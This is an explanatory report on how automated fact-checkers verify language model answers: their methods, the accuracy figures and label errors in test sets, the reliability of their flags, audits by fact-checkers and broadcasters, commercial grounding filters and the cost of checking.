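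Saeed and Razniewski's system searches only for the name of the article's subject, not for the claim, so it retrieves the same evidence whether the article places the tower in Rome or in Paris. It fetches the full Wikipedia article if there is one. In a separate check, meant to cover subjects that Wikipedia lacks, it searches 133 vetted sites, such as other encyclopedias, government pages and news agencies, and keeps up to three pages. This second search excludes Wikipedia and copies of it. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, then compares up to ten claims from the article being checked with the evidence.

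The system therefore misses evidence in articles about other subjects. A page about the 1889 World's Fair might confirm a claim about the Eiffel Tower that the tower's own article leaves out, but this checker would never open that page. So the method suits encyclopedia articles, which have one obvious subject, better than answers that cover several.

### Checking against a supplied document

Sometimes nobody needs to search because the evidence came with the task, as when a model summarises a report. Even after a web search, the last step is the same: does this passage support this claim? *MiniCheck*, a 2024 system whose name still turns up in most comparisons, does only that step. *MiniCheck* (2024) writes it as a function of a document $D$ and a claim $c$:

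$$M(D, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The output is 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Inside, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 normally counts as supported. Raising that threshold catches more false claims and also rejects more true ones. With several documents $D_1, D_2, \dots$, the verdict is

$$\max_j M(D_j, c)$$

so one supporting document is enough. If nine pages contradict a claim and one unreliable page supports it, the claim passes. That is harmless when the documents are trustworthy, but not when they come from an open search.

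Judging whether the evidence supports a claim is harder than it looks. In one example, a model summarised an interview about flight delays by writing that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one. To catch the error, a checker has to notice that the sentence makes two claims, that the expert rejects the weather excuse and that the expert rejects the labour excuse, and then combine remarks from different parts of the transcript.

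Few training examples of this kind existed, so MiniCheck's designers had GPT-4 make them. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. For "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", these might be "The tower opened in the year of the Paris World's Fair" and "The fair took place in 1889". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and another missing one of them, which usually doesn't. A second method started from real documents and removed sentences one at a time. The designers trained a model with 770 million weights on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost.

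Low cost matters because there is so much to check. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which came out of the MiniCheck project, contains human-labelled claims and documents. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, by the people who run the benchmark, estimates that checking all of it could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

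MiniCheck returns a label without a reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-weight model that also explains its verdict. A larger model wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those that came with the right label and raised the probability their own model gave that label. They then trained it further by rewarding it for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. FaithLens scored 86.4 on 12 sets of claims, ahead of MiniCheck's newer 7-billion-weight version (80.7) and level with GPT-5.2 (86.1), a leading OpenAI model at the time. Running 1,200 checks cost 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Splitting the claims further beforehand raised FaithLens's score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6.

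Those scores are macro-F1, an average that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, on test data from which other researchers had removed ambiguous and mislabelled items. The public leaderboard uses the original data and ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's detection rate and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50. By November 2026, the best single model on the leaderboard was nimble-v4-max, with an average of 79.45. It has 27 billion weights and comes from Bespoke Labs, the company that made the larger MiniCheck.

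*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a score of 79.51 for a system that puts each claim to two or three models from different companies and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The score's margin of error is about a point either way, so the two are tied. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. The system averaged a detection rate of 77.2% and a false-alarm rate of 18.1% across the leaderboard's 11 datasets. Both rates were lower for one of its component models used alone, at 66.6% and 10.9%.

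The scores from FaithLens and the leaderboard can't be compared directly. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, the leaderboard's top systems score about 60, barely better than guessing, while FaithLens scores 79.6 on a cleaned version. Some of that gap probably comes from faulty labels in the original version rather than better checking.

Even a good document checker is limited by what its document covers. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests tools for finding factual errors in reviews of scientific papers. Its full system scored 63.0 on a scale where 50 is chance. Using the larger MiniCheck for the judging step lowered the score to 54.0. MiniCheck had to compare every statement with the paper under review, even statements about things the paper doesn't cover.

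### When the evidence doesn't settle the claim

MiniCheck has two verdicts, and its "unsupported" verdict covers both claims that the document contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Its designers merged these cases because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. That's fine for checking a summary, which should contain neither kind of claim. The distinction matters when checking facts about the world, because an answer needs correcting if the evidence contradicts it, whereas a claim without enough evidence may well be true and needs further research.

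LLMpedia shows how much a reported result can depend on the treatment of claims that the evidence doesn't settle. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% lacked enough evidence. A checker with only two verdicts would have reported nearly a third of the claims as unsupported, which many readers would take to mean false. One that ignored the unsettled claims would have reported a precision of about 98%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model was wrong.

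The 1.2% figure is uncertain. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind. The person found only 24 refuted claims in the sample, so at least nine of the checker's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. False claims that the checker failed to refute would matter more. It judged so many claims to lack enough evidence that each of the 33 sampled from that group represents almost 1% of everything GPT-5-mini wrote. If one of them was false, the true rate of refuted claims would be nearly double.

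A third verdict also creates a loophole if the score leaves out unsettled claims, because a model can then do well by writing about things nobody has documented. Counting unsettled claims as errors would close the loophole, but a model would then lose points for claims that are true but obscure. A filter has the same problem, because it has to either block or pass the 30% of claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

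Even when a checker finds plenty of evidence, the sources may disagree. FactSearch labels every claim "factual" or "not factual", and in a demonstration it rejected a claim that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. The results in the sources it found varied with the disease, the vaccine and what the study measured, so "not factual" is a crude label for a statement that is often true. Fang and Mackenzie defend this strictness because, they argue, accepting a fabricated claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

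FaStfact labels each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, lacking enough evidence, or unverifiable. Unverifiable claims are opinions and vague statements that the splitter should have filtered out, and FaStfact drops them from the count. Claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence both count as non-supported in the final score, so readers have to check the individual verdicts to tell them apart.

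### Running the same check twice

A checker that uses live search may give a different verdict next month even if nobody has changed the checker. Fang and Mackenzie point out that commercial search results vary with time, location and software version, and that outsiders can't see how the company ranks pages. If a model's score drops between January and June, either the model or the search engine may have got worse. This ambiguity is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting changes in a model.

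Fang and Mackenzie's remedy is to run the search software themselves. FactSearch sends its queries through SearXNG, a free program that combines results from five search engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo. This lets researchers fix and publish the settings, but which pages come first still depends on those five engines. Fang and Mackenzie acknowledge that results will also change as the web and the engines' indexes change.

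On 50 questions with answers, FactSearch judged 91.1% of claims correctly and FacTool 84.1%, both using GPT-4. FacTool searched through Google, and the two researchers credit FactSearch's wider range of search engines for part of the gain. But they took FacTool's figures from its 2023 paper, so the two systems searched the web years apart. The improvement could come from the engines, the instructions or newer pages.

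If a checker saves the passages behind each verdict, other people can judge them again without searching, and any disagreement must then be about how to read the evidence. But saved passages go out of date, and they cover only the claims people had thought to check at the time. The model that gives the verdicts may also become unavailable. Hobbs and Hinson used fixed versions of three commercial models, and they warn that an exact rerun may become impossible once the companies change or retire them.

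## How often are the checkers right?

Researchers test a checker by running it on claims that people have already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. Accuracy figures published in 2025 and 2026 range from under 30% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Some tests give the checker the right passage, while others require it to search. A surprising number of the labels are also wrong.

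A checker's accuracy is also easier to interpret alongside the score it would get by giving every claim the same label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, 66 of them false. The model scored 65%, while a program that called every claim false would have scored 66%. The model did better than that program when averaged across AVeriTeC's four labels, with 57.6% against 25%, but the overall score doesn't show this.

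### Which stage fails most

In January 2026 Lin and colleagues published FactArena, a benchmark that compares models at each stage of a check. Sixteen models split complicated claims into parts, drew evidence from a Google search and gave a verdict with reasons. At each stage, a panel of four models compared the work of two unnamed competitors and picked the better one. No model judged its own work. The wins and losses gave each competitor a rating $R$, as in chess, where the chance that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

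$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

OpenAI's o3 came first at every stage, with an overall rating of 1,320. DeepSeek-R1 came second with 1,128, a gap that means o3 would be expected to win about three quarters of their contests under the rating formula. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most accurate verdicts (66.5%) but ranked only fourth overall. Newer models have since replaced all three.

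FactArena can't show which stage fails most, because its ratings only compare models with each other. Even if all sixteen models were terrible at finding evidence, their ratings for that stage would still average about 1,000. The ratings vary less for splitting claims (899 to 1,188) than for finding evidence (845 to 1,352). Accuracy was low partly because each model saw only the title and snippet of Google's top result. Some of the correct verdicts may have come from memory. When the team reversed the meaning of 85 claims that every model had judged correctly, average accuracy fell to 68%.

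A better way to find the weak stage is to fix one stage and see how much the score improves. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues did this in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), using two Llama 3.1 models and four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the passages found by search with passages chosen by human annotators. On one set, informal social-media posts about climate, the larger model was right 54% of the time with no evidence and 35% of the time with the search results.

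Pavlíček and colleagues gave their checker small collections of passages in which the evidence was hard to miss, and it found everything it needed for 226 of 228 claims. It still got 19% of verdicts wrong on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, and 35% wrong on AVeriTeC. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The checker found the sentence that refutes this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule then changed it to "not enough information".

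That rule was one of several that Pavlíček and colleagues had added to make the checker cautious. The checker wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

When the same checker had to search all of Wikipedia, or tens of thousands of archived web pages, its accuracy fell by another 17 to 29 points. That is close to what Usmanova and colleagues found, so finding the evidence is probably the weakest stage in an open search. Letting the model search repeatedly didn't recover the loss. But a small model would still make many mistakes even with perfect evidence.

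Small differences between checkers may also be noise. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same model twice on their 293 claims, with identical requests, and 20 verdicts changed.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

Many apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims from 14 test sets. Each came with a document and a label for whether the document supports the claim. Four leading models judged every claim, and where a model disagreed with the label, other model judges assessed its reasoning. This left 344 claims on which a model had made a plausible case against the label. Two people then examined each of these:

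| What the two people found | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model argued well against a label, it was clearly mistaken only one time in five. Ambiguous claims often depended on something the document left out. For example, a football report might support a claim about the "Red Devils" only if the reader knows this is a nickname for Manchester United.

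Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous claims changed which checkers looked best. The larger version of MiniCheck, the small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1, an older OpenAI model, rose from 72.7 to 85.4. In one set of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported dropped from 47 to 21. Under the original labels, a checker would have lost points for correctly accepting some of the claims that were later relabelled or dropped.

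Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original test sets, because they had already removed many vague claims and rebalanced the rest. They also looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four models disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four accepted. Corrections found this way also tend to raise models' scores.

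Rewriting claims by machine can introduce label errors. One FactArena claim began as a true statement that the goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel won a world's-best award in 1992 and 1993. A model rewrote it twice to make it harder. The final version still includes both awards but adds that people debate whether those years were the peak of his career. It is labelled "refuted", which is hard to defend.

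### Claims that specialists get wrong

Labelling is harder when the annotator has to find the evidence too. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long research reports that AI agents write by combining many sources. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check.

The team recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their specialty, and AI agents wrote reports answering them. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and labelled around 40 sentences in each. They knew the work included hidden test items and that they had to pass these to receive full pay.

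The hidden items were 143 sentences whose correct labels the team already knew. The team had made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence. In one, it changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, it swapped the findings of two papers. The other 23 sentences made narrow claims that their cited sources confirmed.

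Working unassisted, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these sentences correctly (87 of 143), whereas someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. The specialists missed more than a quarter of the planted errors even if all 87 correct answers were on false sentences, and nearly half if they got all the true sentences right.

Huang and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of expert labels wasn't good enough to score checkers against, so they made the labels open to challenge. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score:

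1. A checker gives a verdict and reasons for every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or another model, compares this with the reasons behind the current label and changes the label only if the new case is stronger.
4. The checker is scored against the revised labels, which become a new numbered version of the benchmark.

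The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger checker. Their accuracy on the hidden sentences rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, they improved by accepting most of the checker's valid corrections and rejecting most of its mistaken ones. Based on the published percentages, the specialists had been wrong on 56 sentences. The checker was right on 40 of those, and they accepted its correction on 32. On another 23 sentences, the specialist was right and the checker wrong, and the specialist switched to the checker's answer on only four.

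The three extra rounds of auditing together took only about a third of the specialists' time, because there were fewer disputes in each round. The first labelling took the rest.

The main weakness is that nobody reviews a label unless a checker disputes it. On the remaining 16 of the 56 sentences, the specialist and the checker were both wrong, and the first audit corrected none of those labels. A later checker might catch the errors, but only if it doesn't make the same ones.

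The labels could also drift towards the biases of the checkers used to revise them. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, was the challenger in the last two rounds and then scored highest on the benchmark it had helped to revise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the general risk. They plan to use models for most future audits, with experts reviewing the labels again once more than 5% have changed, and to keep testing accuracy on the hidden sentences. Those sentences can help detect drift, but most contain errors that the team planted, so they might not reveal it on claims where the right answer is disputed.

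The checkers performed very differently on the final version of the labels. The false-alarm rates below follow directly from the published results, but the detection rates are estimates based on the published precision and accuracy.

| Checker | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 78% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 25% |
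| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 80% |

SAFE matched crowd workers on 72% of simple facts. Here it caught about as many false sentences as DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected 59% of the true ones. It reads only search snippets, and the support for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. The scoring also raised the rejection rate, because a sentence failed if any one of its claims did. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of true claims will reject about 41% of true sentences with five claims, assuming the errors are independent.

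GPT-Researcher, an AI research agent that the team adapted for checking, had the opposite problem and accepted nearly every claim, because it treated pages on a claim's topic as evidence for it. DeepFact-Eval avoids both problems by summarising whole documents and then asking follow-up questions about the details the claim depends on.

### What counts as the right answer

When the labels are unreliable, a checker's score measures agreement with the labels more than it measures truth. Suppose a checker is right with probability $a$ and a label is right with probability $l$. If there are two possible verdicts and the errors are independent, the share of verdicts that match the labels is

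$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\,l + (1-a)(1-l)$$

A perfect checker would score 60.8% against labels as accurate as the specialists' first attempt. A checker that is right 90% of the time would score about 59% against those labels and 83% against labels as accurate as the final ones. If the checker and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes, the score will be too high rather than too low.

Errors that researchers plant themselves are the safest ground truth, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. But planted errors cover only the kinds of error the researchers thought of. For other kinds, a label is much more useful if it comes with evidence that other people can inspect.

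Some labels in SciFact, a set of claims about biomedical research, are too broad or out of date. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labeled "true". The attached study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant is known to raise the risk. Huang and colleagues could see that the label went too far because the evidence was attached. Another label, on the heart risks of ADHD drugs, matched an older study but went out of date when newer research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

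The team also had experts review cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with older test sets. On ExpertQA, the set of answers to specialists' questions, it disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts judged 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and sided with the checker on 28. They were allowed to use language models, so their judgements weren't fully independent of AI. The checker did worse on SciFact, where experts sided with the original label in six of the ten disputes they could settle by comparing the two sides' evidence.

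### How far to trust a flag

Readers need more than a checker's accuracy to judge how likely a flag is to be right. They also need the base rate, which is the share of checked claims that are false.

A lower false-alarm rate makes a checker's flags much more reliable. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so about 32% of its flags are right. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 83% would be right.

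With $D$ for the detection rate, $F$ for the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share of claims that are false, the general rule is

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{D}{F} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last fraction shrinks as the model being checked gets better. Even if the checker doesn't change, its flags become less trustworthy because there are fewer false claims to catch and more true ones to flag by mistake. The table shows the share of flags that are right, with the detection rate held at 90%.

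| False claims per 1,000 | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 96% |
| 50 | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |

If a new model makes a fifth as many errors, the checker's false-alarm rate also has to fall to about a fifth of what it was to keep the flags as reliable as before. Otherwise most flags will be wrong, and users will probably start ignoring them. The detection rate may fall too, if the remaining errors are subtle.

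On hard material, current checkers have false-alarm rates well above 1%, unless they miss most of the errors, as GPT-Researcher does. Leaving out the planted errors, 27% of the sentences in the DeepFact reports were unsupported. At that rate, nearly four in five flags from DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would be right. If only 5% of sentences were unsupported, about one in three flags would be right.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of made-up references, shows how to work around this problem. The researchers looked up the titles of works cited in scientific papers and counted those that matched nothing in the databases. The rate of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022, before chatbots were common, so they took it as their checker's own error rate. The rate rose sharply in 2023, and they counted only the excess as hallucinated. This gives an estimate for the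 whole literature, but they don't use it to label any single reference as fake.

### Easy claims and hard ones

Checkers do best when there is one clear place to look, as when they check whether a cited work exists. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) compares a reference's details with a scholarly database, and it caught 94 of 100 fabricated references that had turned up in real use. The six it missed combined several kinds of deception. Mismatched authors were the most useful clue.

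All 100 references were fake, so that test can't show how often the tool rejects real ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five other citation checkers and found them useful for early warnings. But the tools sometimes misread references and their databases had gaps, and either problem can make a genuine work look invented.

The closest figures for names, dates and similar facts come from tests on simple factual claims. FactSearch scored 91.1% on such claims, and the small model that Pavlíček and colleagues used scored 81% on FEVER when the evidence was easy to find.

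Specialist claims are much harder to check, mostly because the right evidence is hard to find. In tests by Seo and colleagues, o1 scored 93.2 on SciFact when given the right document. The best system that had to find the document itself scored 70.0 in tests by Usmanova and colleagues. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the second test had three possible verdicts instead of two, but the gap is large. On a set of climate claims that annotators themselves often disagreed about, the best accuracy was only 45%.

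Checkers make mistakes with numbers even when the evidence is available. The same o1 model scored 75.1 on CoverBench, whose claims often require reading financial tables or other structured data. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which a model gets a claim wrong because the claim spells out a number that the source gives in digits. A date is easier to check when it appears on the page in the same form than when the checker has to calculate or convert it.

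Checkers' accuracy on recent claims is harder to measure. In *CAAFC* (2026), a checker built on Llama 3.3 was right on 90.8% of 196 claims that appeared after the model's release, about the same as on older claims. This suggests that a checker can handle new claims if it finds good evidence. But *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that many supposedly new test claims concern old events or established policies, so a model can often judge them from what it learned in training. Accuracy on breaking news could therefore be much lower.

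Accuracy also varies by language. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested older models on 61,514 claims and found notably lower accuracy in Serbian, Arabic and Polish than in other languages.

Checkers do worst on claims with conflicting evidence or too little evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either type. The two types made up only 13 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims in their own sample, so a checker can fail on nearly all of them and still have a respectable overall score.

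## Who runs these checks today, and what do they cost?

Fact-checking charities, broadcasters, testing firms and AI developers all compare language model answers with outside evidence. Most of this work is auditing. Companies also sell filters that check every answer, but the best-known ones compare answers only with documents the customer supplies. Checking everything a popular chatbot writes against the web would be very expensive.

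### Fact-checkers

In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day and recording their answers. Full Fact aims to create a public benchmark that others can audit and to publish the results in full, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 after ten weeks of daily questions. The charity scores answers on five criteria:

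- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, or the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- Consistency: the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

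In the first phase, people annotated several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and on some of the more sensitive questions no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. They also credited sources unevenly. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

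Several models gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An automatic checker could easily miss this error. Prescriptions, for example, are free everywhere in the UK except England, where many adults pay. A search to check a chatbot's claim that adults have to pay will find plenty of official pages that support it, even though the claim is wrong for someone in Cardiff. Full Fact's annotators had benchmark answers to compare with, so they could see which caveats were missing.

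Asking every day catches errors that come and go. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days. A single test has a 5% chance of catching the error, while 70 daily tests have a much better one:

$$1 - 0.95^{70} \approx 97\%$$

This assumes that each day's answer is independent of the others. Scoring the answers is laborious. One chatbot answering 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, and scoring them all on five criteria would take 7,700 judgements. The benchmark can show that a kind of failure happens, but it has too few questions to measure how common that failure is in ordinary use.

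Starting in February, Full Fact used a different method. Just before publishing each fact check, its staff put neutral questions about the false claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, so the chatbots couldn't find the charity's article and repeat it. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors in five months, on subjects that included AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out. Some models later corrected themselves. The 39 is a count rather than an error rate, and the questions were harder than average because they concerned falsehoods already spreading online.

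### Broadcasters and bigger audits

The latest large audit by broadcasters is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants a shared set of 30 news questions. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding opinions that the cited source doesn't contain).

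They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. That figure is easy to misread as an error rate. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), which included missing sources and links that didn't support the text. Significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations, affected 20%. Gemini also raised the average a good deal:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
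|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. The prompts may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use, because they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, for instance, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as a serious source and linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer.

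The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome. Their report calls for more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and for regulators to consider stepping in. But they also reported an improvement in the BBC's results, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study to 37%.

The figures are now old. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the audit, stresses the need for continuous monitoring and says the organisers were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the same 45% figure, which describes products from more than a year earlier.

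*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a newer test with better results. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chatbots' better results don't necessarily conflict with Full Fact's August analysis, because well-known propaganda has often been debunked somewhere on the web already, whereas Full Fact asked its questions before its own debunking existed.

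Other audits are much larger. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products to American voters' questions about 63 election races. The study found inaccurate and outdated information, with large differences between products and between English and Spanish. At one minute per answer, reading them all would take a person about 2,500 hours, so an audit on this scale almost has to use software for most of the checking. Its results will then be wrong where the software misses an error or flags a correct answer.

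The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, simplified the comparison by choosing questions that have an official answer. Its researchers generated more than 22,000 questions that a citizen might ask, such as how to apply for a benefit, matched each one to official text on the British government's website, and compared models' answers with that text. This covers far more than 22 questions do, but only subjects on which the government has published an answer.

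### Test firms

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer from memory, without searching the web. A grading model compares each answer with a reference answer. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines to answer $a$ times, the two main scores are

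$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and declining to answer loses none. This removes much of the reward for guessing found in ordinary benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis's newest hallucination rates vary widely between models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

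These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so they measure how readily it guesses instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gives 12 wrong answers and declines the other eight. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another model that gets 40 right, gives 15 wrong answers and declines 45 has a rate of only 25%, even though it gave three more wrong answers than the first.

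A fixed set of questions is good for comparing models, because every model gets the same questions and the reference answers are prepared in advance. But it doesn't check the answers people receive when they use a chatbot. A chatbot may search the web before answering, follow hidden instructions from the company that runs it, and write several paragraphs where the test requires a name or a number. Its users also ask about events from the same day. And a test that covers 6,000 facts can't detect an error in any other fact.

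### Developers' own graders

Developers can test answers on a wider range of real questions than outsiders can, because they have their users' conversations. OpenAI explained how it does this in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), a document published alongside the model to describe its tests. OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, let GPT-5 answer them with web browsing on, and had a grading model, also with web access, look for minor and major factual errors.

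In separate tests, OpenAI used its o3 model to check long answers. The model listed the factual claims in each answer, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. This is close to SAFE's procedure, except that each batch shares one request, which saves money.

On the ChatGPT prompts, the share of claims with an error was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3, and 78% fewer answers contained a major error. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

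That is very similar to the 72% agreement between SAFE and crowd workers, and it has the same weakness. Agreement of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. Two judges who each flagged a random tenth of all claims, without reading any of them, would agree 82% of the time:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

OpenAI's grader surely did better than chance, and the sample may have contained many more errors than usual. But outsiders would have learned much more from a detection rate and a false-alarm rate than from a single agreement figure. GPT-5 is also long out of date.

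### Filters for sale

Cloud companies sell filters to businesses that build their own chatbots. Amazon's is the "contextual grounding check" in Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for language models. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, the customer supplies a source text, the user's question and the model's answer. The filter gives the answer one score for how well the source supports it and another for how relevant it is to the question. If either score is below a threshold the customer chose, the filter blocks the answer and the user sees a prepared message. The documentation listed summarising text and answering single questions as supported uses, and excluded chatbot conversations.

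Microsoft's version, "groundedness detection" in Azure AI Content Safety, also compares an answer with documents the customer supplies. In 2025 it had a fast mode that only flagged unsupported text and a slower one that gave reasons. It could also rewrite the unsupported parts to agree with the documents.

Both products test whether an answer is faithful to the customer's documents, not whether it is true. Suppose a shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30 but forgets to update the document behind its chatbot. The filter will pass an answer that says 14 days and may block one that correctly says 30. For a business that keeps its documents up to date, this is a reasonable trade-off, because the filter doesn't need to search the web and the customer controls the evidence. A general chatbot has no such document to compare answers with.

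### What a check costs

Checking a text with web searches incurs a charge for each search and for the model that reads the results. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these costs with the cost of producing the text. For the study, seven language models wrote misleading news-style articles on 60 topics, using seven prompting methods. Some articles were entirely invented, and others were distorted rewrites of real news. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles with web searches. The table gives average costs per article for five of the models and for all seven together.

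| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
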